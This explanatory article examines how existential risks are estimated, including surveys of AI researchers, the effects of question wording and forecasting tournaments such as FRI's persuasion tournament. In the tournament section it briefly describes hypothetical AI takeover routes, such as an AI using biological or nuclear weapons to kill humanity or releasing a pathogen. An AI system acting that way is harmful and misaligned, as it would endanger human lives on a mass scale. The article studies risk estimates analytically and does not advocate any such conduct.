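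The evidence behind the rows is very uneven. Astronomers can count asteroids, and humanity's record of survival limits how high the risk from all natural hazards is likely to be. For AI, Ord started from surveys in which researchers in the field gave about an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His total of 1 in 10 for AI then implies a chance of about 1 in 5 that such machines, once built, lead to catastrophe, and this second number is his own judgement.

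Ord also gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival would fall to one half in less than 400 years, so he must expect the risk to drop after this century.

Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Other people's estimates differ from his by more than that. William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher, put the existential risk in the 21st century at 1%. James Fodor, replying to *The Precipice*, estimated 0.05% for unaligned AI, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics, which is more than 10,000 times lower. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe and, for pandemics, only extinction.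 He added that nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

Other estimators have been just as frank about how rough their numbers are. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number," and that he would give different numbers if asked again. In a single interview in 2014, Stuart Armstrong, then at FHI, gave 50%, 40% and 33% as the chance of humanity not surviving AI.

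Current and former employees of AI companies have recently given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time horizon. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow development. The two figures are not comparable, because a 50% risk over all future time could mean a very small risk in the next three years.

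Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

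Beard and colleagues describe several ways to make an individual estimate easier to check. An author can split the risk into separate threats and give a probability for each, as Ord did. The author can also state how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and the two figures need not add up to 100%. Human adaptability, for example, might support a 30% probability of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability of dying out, with the remaining 60% left open. A formula then combines the pieces of evidence. Readers can reject one piece and recalculate, which they can't do with a figure like Rees's.

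A few hours of training with free tools teaches most people to state their uncertainty reliably, at least on questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues found that few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention such training. The researchers rate individual judgement very low for handling uncertainty, and suspect that people become more biased when an estimate is attributed to them.

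### The 2008 survey

Pooling many people's judgements might cancel out some individual errors. FHI tried this at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, where participants filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
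|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
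| Overall risk of extinction | | | 19% |

The answers for natural pandemics fit the fossil evidence. A 0.05% chance over 92 years is about 1 in 184,000 a year, which is below the later upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for all natural hazards.

Participants seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Their median probability for such an AI causing extinction was the same as for it causing a billion deaths. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction was a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

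If the eight separate risks of extinction are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 = 0.836

so the combined risk is 16.4%. The real overlap is larger, since nuclear wars are also wars. Leaving out the separate row for nuclear wars lowers the combined risk to 15.6%. Either way, the result is about three percentage points below the 19% that participants gave for the overall risk.

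The medians for individual hazards need not add up to the median for the total, even if the list of hazards is complete. Suppose three people each see a 10% risk of extinction, one from AI, one from nanotechnology and one from a pandemic, and each gives zero for the other two hazards. The median for every hazard is then zero, while the median for the total is 10%. Unlisted hazards could also account for some of the missing points. Participants suggested a totalitarian world government, ecological collapse and asteroids, among others.

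The medians for individual hazards can also add up to more than the median total. If one person gives 10% to each of two hazards, a second gives 10% only to the first, and a third gives 10% only to the second, the median for each hazard is 10%. These medians add up to 20%, but the median total is 10%. The three-point shortfall in the 2008 survey is therefore not evidence about unknown hazards.

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but acknowledged that some people may have meant them as zero. Leaving out those zeros can raise the median substantially. Suppose nine people answer a question with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 20%, and six leave it blank. The median of the nine answers is 5%, but if all six blanks meant zero, the median of the fifteen would be 1%. People are most likely to skip hazards they consider absurd, so the medians for nanotechnology and AI may be the most inflated.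 Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but didn't report how many people replied or how many skipped each row.

Participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes and had just spent several days hearing about them. A few days later, Sandberg wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) that simply asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Researchers nevertheless continued to use the figures. Aird gave the 2008 survey ten times the quality weighting he gave to Ord, Leslie or Rees. He also noticed that Beard and colleagues' appendix lists the survey's figures for particular hazards without a time frame, although the questionnaire had asked about disasters before 2100.

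### Surveys of AI researchers

No other hazard has a series of expert surveys comparable to the one on AI. FHI ran an early survey at its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011. Thirty-five people answered, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents gave an 18% probability to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad", which the questionnaire described as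 an existential catastrophe.

Earlier surveys in the series polled conference audiences. In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports the results. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

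AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which widened the sample from two publication venues to six. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate most of the recent progress and alarm.

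| Fielded | People asked | Analysed replies and response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI association, most cited authors | 170 (31%) | 2040 | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | 352 (21%) | 2061 | Median 5% |
| 2022 | Authors at two venues | 738 (17%) | 2059 | Median 5% |
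| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 (10%) | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The 2012–13 date isn't comparable with the later ones because it is for AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The risk figures come from two questions. In the first two rows, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In the 2023 and 2024 rows, they gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts asked both questions in 2022, and the median answer to each was 5%.

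For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It excluded people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In the combined answers to three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by about twelve years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The definition had not changed. Either researchers had learned a lot in little more than a year, or their earlier answers were based on very little evidence. The wider sample in 2023 may also have contributed.

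The dates from 2016 onwards are calculated from averaged forecasts, not taken from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. This can hide deep disagreement. If half of the respondents were certain of success by 2030 and half were certain it wouldn't come before 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years. The real answers are less polarised, but individuals still disagree widely.

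### The effect of wording

In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions, so differences between the groups' answers are probably due to the wording.

One group was asked about high-level machine intelligence, and another about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2116, compared with 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. In the latest survey the dates were 2098 and 2042, still 56 years apart.

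Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the automation group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and so had concrete difficulties in mind. A minister who saw only one version would form a very different impression of how much time was left than one who saw only the other. The gap is also larger than the total change in the series since 2016.

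People also tend to forecast later dates when they are given a year and asked for a probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a year. AI Impacts uses both versions and combines the answers, so its result averages two inconsistent sets. Its *FAQ* explains that it keeps all the versions because its early surveys showed that wording mattered.

The extinction question has a similar problem. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. A third version covered only the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%, as if there were no risk after that.

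Each version of the question went to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But wording alone produced a difference between 5% and 10%, which is as large as the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024.

The doubling of the median also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People favour round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who give 10% or more rises from just 49% to 51%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

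### The people who answer

The four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave different answers. Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 24%, while the most cited authors gave it 8%. The combined figure of 18% therefore depended partly on how many people from each group replied. In the 2016 survey, Asian researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while North American researchers expected it within 74.

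People who seek out the subject of AI risk tend to give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. The Harvard survey slightly changed the question AI Impacts had used and took place more than two years later, but the choice to attend probably explains most of the gap. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, said that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2008, had found notably lower estimates.

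A person who works on AI risk may give a high estimate of the risk because she has studied the arguments, or she may have taken the job because she already believed them. A survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether publishing papers on machine learning makes someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

AI Impacts thinks its latest survey sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it draws from. Those researchers have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they also have a financial interest in the technology.

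Non-response is a larger problem. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues had tried to limit this problem, and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but respondents could still differ in opinion from non-respondents of the same seniority, gender or country.

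In the latest survey, about 760 people gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or disempowerment, and about 730 gave less. The share of all 19,874 people invited who held the first view could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if none of those who did not answer agreed, to 96%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but anyone who reports that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk is assuming that those who did not answer have similar views to those who did.

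Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a similar result from a separate poll by the technology news site Cybernews, in which more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. The poll offers only weak support because it was small and asked a different question. It may also suffer from the same kind of non-response.

People who assign a high probability to a risk aren't always highly concerned about it. Portfolio cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, while fewer than half were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can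 still spend more time worrying about things she considers nearly certain. It is also possible that people who answer "10%" don't fully believe it.

### Shared errors

The usual argument for averaging opinions is that independent random errors cancel out, so the average of a large group's estimates will be close to the truth. Beard and colleagues point out that this fails when people share a bias, as members of close-knit research communities probably do.

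Even a modest amount of shared error cancels most of the benefit of a large sample. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the average of n people's answers is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 1,489 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about extinction, but researchers in one field read the same papers and react to the same new systems, so it can't be close to zero. Inviting thousands more of them would give a more precise measure of what the field believes, with almost no effect on how likely the field is to be right.

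*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The researchers warn that these answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Treating the result as confirmation of the human surveys might therefore count the same opinions twice.

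Experts' estimates can influence one another. Ord drew on surveys of AI researchers to arrive at his estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. His book, *The Precipice*, has since become one of the best-known sources on the subject, and people who have read it may repeat his figure in later surveys.

### Biases in judging risk

In his chapter on cognitive biases in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book, Yudkowsky drew mostly on psychology experiments about everyday matters. He argued that the mistakes people made in those experiments would also affect judgements about the end of the world.

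The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains often fail to buy insurance, apparently because they can't imagine a flood worse than the ones they remember. Nobody has a human extinction to remember, so the heuristic should lead people to underestimate that risk, though vivid films about killer robots may lead them to overestimate it.

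The conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it contains, can also distort estimates. In 1982, psychologists asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although any invasion followed by a break would also count as a break. The AI researchers who gave 10% to a catastrophe from loss of control, against 5% for one from any cause, followed the same pattern.

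Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a related effect, which they called unpacking bias, had influenced the 2008 survey. People tend to give a category a higher probability after someone has listed its members. A participant who had just considered eight ways for humanity to die out may have given a higher total probability of extinction than she would have before reading the list.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known experiment, psychologists spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Estimates of existential risk are especially prone to anchoring because respondents have few facts to correct them with. A respondent who has heard Ord's estimate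 of 1 in 10 may simply adjust it a little.

People are also overconfident. In one study, participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity, but about 43% of the true values lay outside those ranges, instead of 2%. If AI experts are similarly overconfident, their forecasts of arrival dates need much wider ranges, which would raise the chance of both very early and very late arrival.

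Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were. Someone who knows that the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange may conclude that it was never very dangerous, and be just as confident about new weapons. Scope neglect makes people almost indifferent to the size of a problem. In one experiment, different groups were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Scope neglect affects how much people value preventing a catastrophe more than how likely they think it is, but the two are hard to separate when respondents confuse likelihood with concern.

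These findings are a good reason to distrust the estimates, but they don't show how to correct them. Availability bias alone could push an estimate in either direction, and nobody has measured how much any of these biases affects estimates of extinction risk. A critic can therefore argue that the estimates are too high, or too low, by mentioning only the biases that support that conclusion.

### The meaning of a median

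A median of 10% means that at least half of the people who answered a particular question gave 10% or more. It measures opinion fairly well if the sample is representative, but it doesn't measure how often civilisations with advanced AI die out, so a precise median doesn't mean that the risk itself is known precisely.

The median is not always the right summary for someone making a decision. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 60%, and a minister doesn't know which to trust. The median is 5%, but if she gives each expert a one in three chance of being right, her own probability should be the mean, 22%. However, a few careless or extreme answers can dominate the mean. In the AI surveys, the mean has been about two to three times the median, so a funder who multiplies the mean by billions of lives will get about two to three times as many expected deaths as one who uses the median.

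Multiplying medians is another common mistake. Say three people estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that, if it does, it causes extinction. The first gives 90% and 50%, the second 50% and 2%, and the third 10% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two figures gives overall estimates of 45%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%. But multiplying the median for each step, 50% and 10%, gives 5%. Filling in a chain of steps like Carlsmith's with survey medians can therefore give a result that no respondent believes.

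The researcher Alexey Turchin has argued that people planning for safety should look at the earliest plausible arrival of powerful AI, not the median. If the median forecast is correct, preparations timed to it have a 50% chance of being too late. But surveys are least reliable at the early end of the range, because estimates there depend on how a few people judge unlikely events.

Beard and colleagues rate simple averaging of experts' opinions as medium for rigour but low for handling uncertainty and for usefulness to policymakers. Respondents usually spend a few minutes on each question, see no counterarguments and are never scored on their accuracy. AI Impacts' surveys are a good record of how opinion has shifted among published researchers, because the questions have stayed the same. To find out whether some people's opinions deserve more weight than others', researchers have to score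 their forecasts on questions whose answers become known, as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do.

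## Structured elicitation and forecasting tournaments

Structured elicitation, unlike a plain survey of experts, has set rules for training, discussion, revision, weighting or scoring. Researchers hope that people will answer more carefully if they have to give reasons, hear objections or be scored.

### Delphi, IDEA and horizon scanning

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it. The experts then revise their estimates, sometimes over several rounds.

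Suppose five experts put the chance of a laboratory accident at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40%. A survey would give a median of 2% or a mean of 9.6%, and nobody would find out why the fifth expert said 40%. In a Delphi study, she has to explain her estimate. If she knows about a design fault that the others missed, they should move towards her, and if she misread the question, she can correct her answer. Because the answers are anonymous, the others can't defer to the most senior person on the panel.

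Beard and colleagues warn that some participants may change their answers only to avoid spoiling a shared result. A narrow range of answers in the last round could therefore mean that the experts have pooled their knowledge, or that some stopped arguing. Discussion can also polarize a group if people start to identify with opposing sides.

Existential risk researchers helped to develop the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants look into the question, then argue about it directly instead of reading anonymous summaries. Each person then submits a final estimate anonymously, and the organiser averages these rather than seeking consensus. Anonymity lets someone who lost the argument but still believes she is right say so without embarrassment.

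Horizon scanning uses similar rules to look for hazards that nobody has listed yet. In a typical scan, participants nominate emerging issues, score them privately, discuss the highest-scoring ones and score them again. Bonnie Wintle and her colleagues at CSER used a Delphi-style process to identify emerging issues in biological engineering. A scan can turn up developments that would not have been on a questionnaire written in advance. But it ranks issues without estimating their probabilities, so the top issue could have a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster.

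In 2020 Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had put a number on existential risk. One obstacle is that some experts refuse to consider the question. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to deny it could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and then got them to work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one expert still called it impossible, because public health measures would always stop it. On a questionnaire, the experts might simply have given a probability of zero, but an interviewer who pushes this hard may also raise their estimates.

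### Giving some experts more weight

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives some experts' answers more weight than others'. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or can soon find out. For each question, they give a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the true value. An expert scores well on calibration if about nine in ten of her ranges contain the true value, and well on informativeness if her ranges are narrow. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get the weight for her answers.

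Say three experts put the chance that a dam fails at 1%, 5% and 20%, and their test scores earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted estimate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.1%

A simple average would be 8.7%. Several studies have found that Cooke's method predicts more accurately than simple averaging.

The weights make sense only if skill on the test questions carries over to the question that matters. An engineer who is good at estimating past dam failures is probably also good at estimating future ones. Human extinction has no past cases to write test questions about, so the organiser would have to ask about something else, such as near-term milestones in AI. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction.

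Test questions are also a poor check on very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If she was right, there was a 90% chance of that result. If the true chance of each event was 1%, there was still a 37% chance of it. The result therefore favours her estimate over one ten times higher by a factor of only about 2.5.

Other ways to weight experts' answers also have problems. Experts can rate one another, but Beard and colleagues think such ratings often mean little. In a study of sea level rise, Bamber and Aspinall asked experts the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. An organiser could give more weight to experts whose answers stayed the same, but this would penalise anyone who had learned something in the meantime.

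The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, identified good forecasters by their track records. It asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and gave each a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Some participants, whom the project called superforecasters, consistently did well on all kinds of questions and outperformed professional intelligence analysts.

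Superforecasters are useful for estimating existential risk only if their skill extends to rare and distant events. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than twelve months ahead. It is unclear whether this was a limit on their ability or whether nobody can forecast that far.

### Rewarding forecasts nobody can score in time

Tetlock's forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they soon found out whether they had been right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report for FHI, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) looked for a substitute for questions about 2050 or 2100, because a forecaster can't learn from feedback that arrives after her death, and a prize awarded in 2100 won't motivate her now.

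The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so the site asks users to answer in good faith. One proposal for a working prediction market is to let people trade something that would help them survive a catastrophe, such as access to a shelter.

One of the two substitutes Karger and colleagues proposed is to forecast early warning signs. If the worry is that AI will disrupt white-collar work by 2040, an organiser can look for several earlier events that would make this more likely. Each sign should correlate strongly with the eventual outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that they don't all measure the same thing. The organiser can then score forecasters against actual events within a few years, but the link between the signs and the outcome starts out as a hunch.

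The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and randomly divides them into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. Everyone can see their scores as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

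Suppose the members of one team put the chance of a pandemic at 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12%, so their median is 2%. If the prize depends on the squared error from that median, someone on the other team who answers 3% has a squared error of 1, and someone who answers 8% has a squared error of 36.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers doesn't obviously produce honest forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all lazily say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone, so the lazy outcome is as stable as the careful one.

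This changes if Bob and Charlie know that one player always does the research. Anna will say 500 million, so they can win only by saying 500 million too, and they need to do the same research to find that number. The argument also assumes that anyone who researches the question thoroughly expects the others to reach the same answer. That is plausible when there is good data, but much less so for the chance of human extinction, on which careful people have disagreed by factors of hundreds.

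The method may also reward conformity. Suppose an article in an obscure language convinces a forecaster that the pandemic risk is 8%. If she expects the other team's median to be 2%, she should score best by answering 2%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. However, one person who finds it won't move the median unless she persuades many teammates.

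A forecaster might also expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. Karger and colleagues answer that superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions, so assuming they are biased is a poor strategy. But most of those questions were about elections, economies and other ordinary events, and a group can be unbiased about those and still share a mistaken view of extinction.

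They tested the method in two studies. In one, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. This is good evidence that asking forecasters to predict one another can motivate them as well as asking them to predict events does, at least on questions that can be resolved quickly.

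In the other study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. A government is most likely to require masks when deaths are rising, so a forecaster could expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate even if she thinks masks save lives. The researchers therefore asked how many people would die if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and compared this with a forecast without the policy. The teams' answers converged, and the researchers thought the teams' recommendations still looked sound in hindsight.

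### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is research director, used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap these two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the main AI question.

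The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before joining mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with FRI, reports that participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This reduces the pressure to conform, because someone who believes 8% can say so and still predict that the group's median will be 2%. But the reciprocal score then rewards only the prediction of others' answers, so participants have less reason to work hard on their own forecasts.

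FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that hazard.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
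| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Hadshar and Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimates for catastrophe were 12% from AI and 20% from any cause. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. They put the chance of extinction from non-human causes at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year, well below the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall derived from humanity's survival.

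The figures for pathogens deserve the least trust. FRI's funders worried that discussing pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without team discussion. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with FRI, reports that only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the later survey. The experts estimated higher overall risks than the superforecasters did, but the two groups' estimates for laboratory leaks and biological attacks were fairly similar. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

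The teams' written arguments show how they used base rates. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams that gave a historical rate estimated it at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Several noted that this could imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. Many forecasters went lower because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene, though others pointed out that travel now spreads diseases faster. For biological weapons, forecasters disagreed about whether to count failed and suspected attacks. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, so their starting rate was usually zero.

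Sceptics argued that an AI would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and it would gain little by hunting them down. Those more worried replied that an AI could use biological weapons, nuclear weapons or a technology nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

The two groups' forecasts for AI extinction were much further apart, in relative terms, for the near future than for 2100.

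| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

One possible explanation is that superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later. FRI tested this in a survey after the tournament by asking participants to assume that AI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world just as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The estimates still differed by a factor of six, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such AI exists.

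### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed all the evidence, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views. People who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where a mistake could soon embarrass them. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

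Some participants blamed the format. One had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread and wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. Another, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", found other participants' notes hard to read. He often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

The experts were also unusual. FRI recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't show what specialists in general believe.

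Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. This pattern suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is affected their answers, though someone could have good independent reasons to worry about all three.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than the rest. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the distant future, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Short-run accuracy doesn't show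 whom to trust either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

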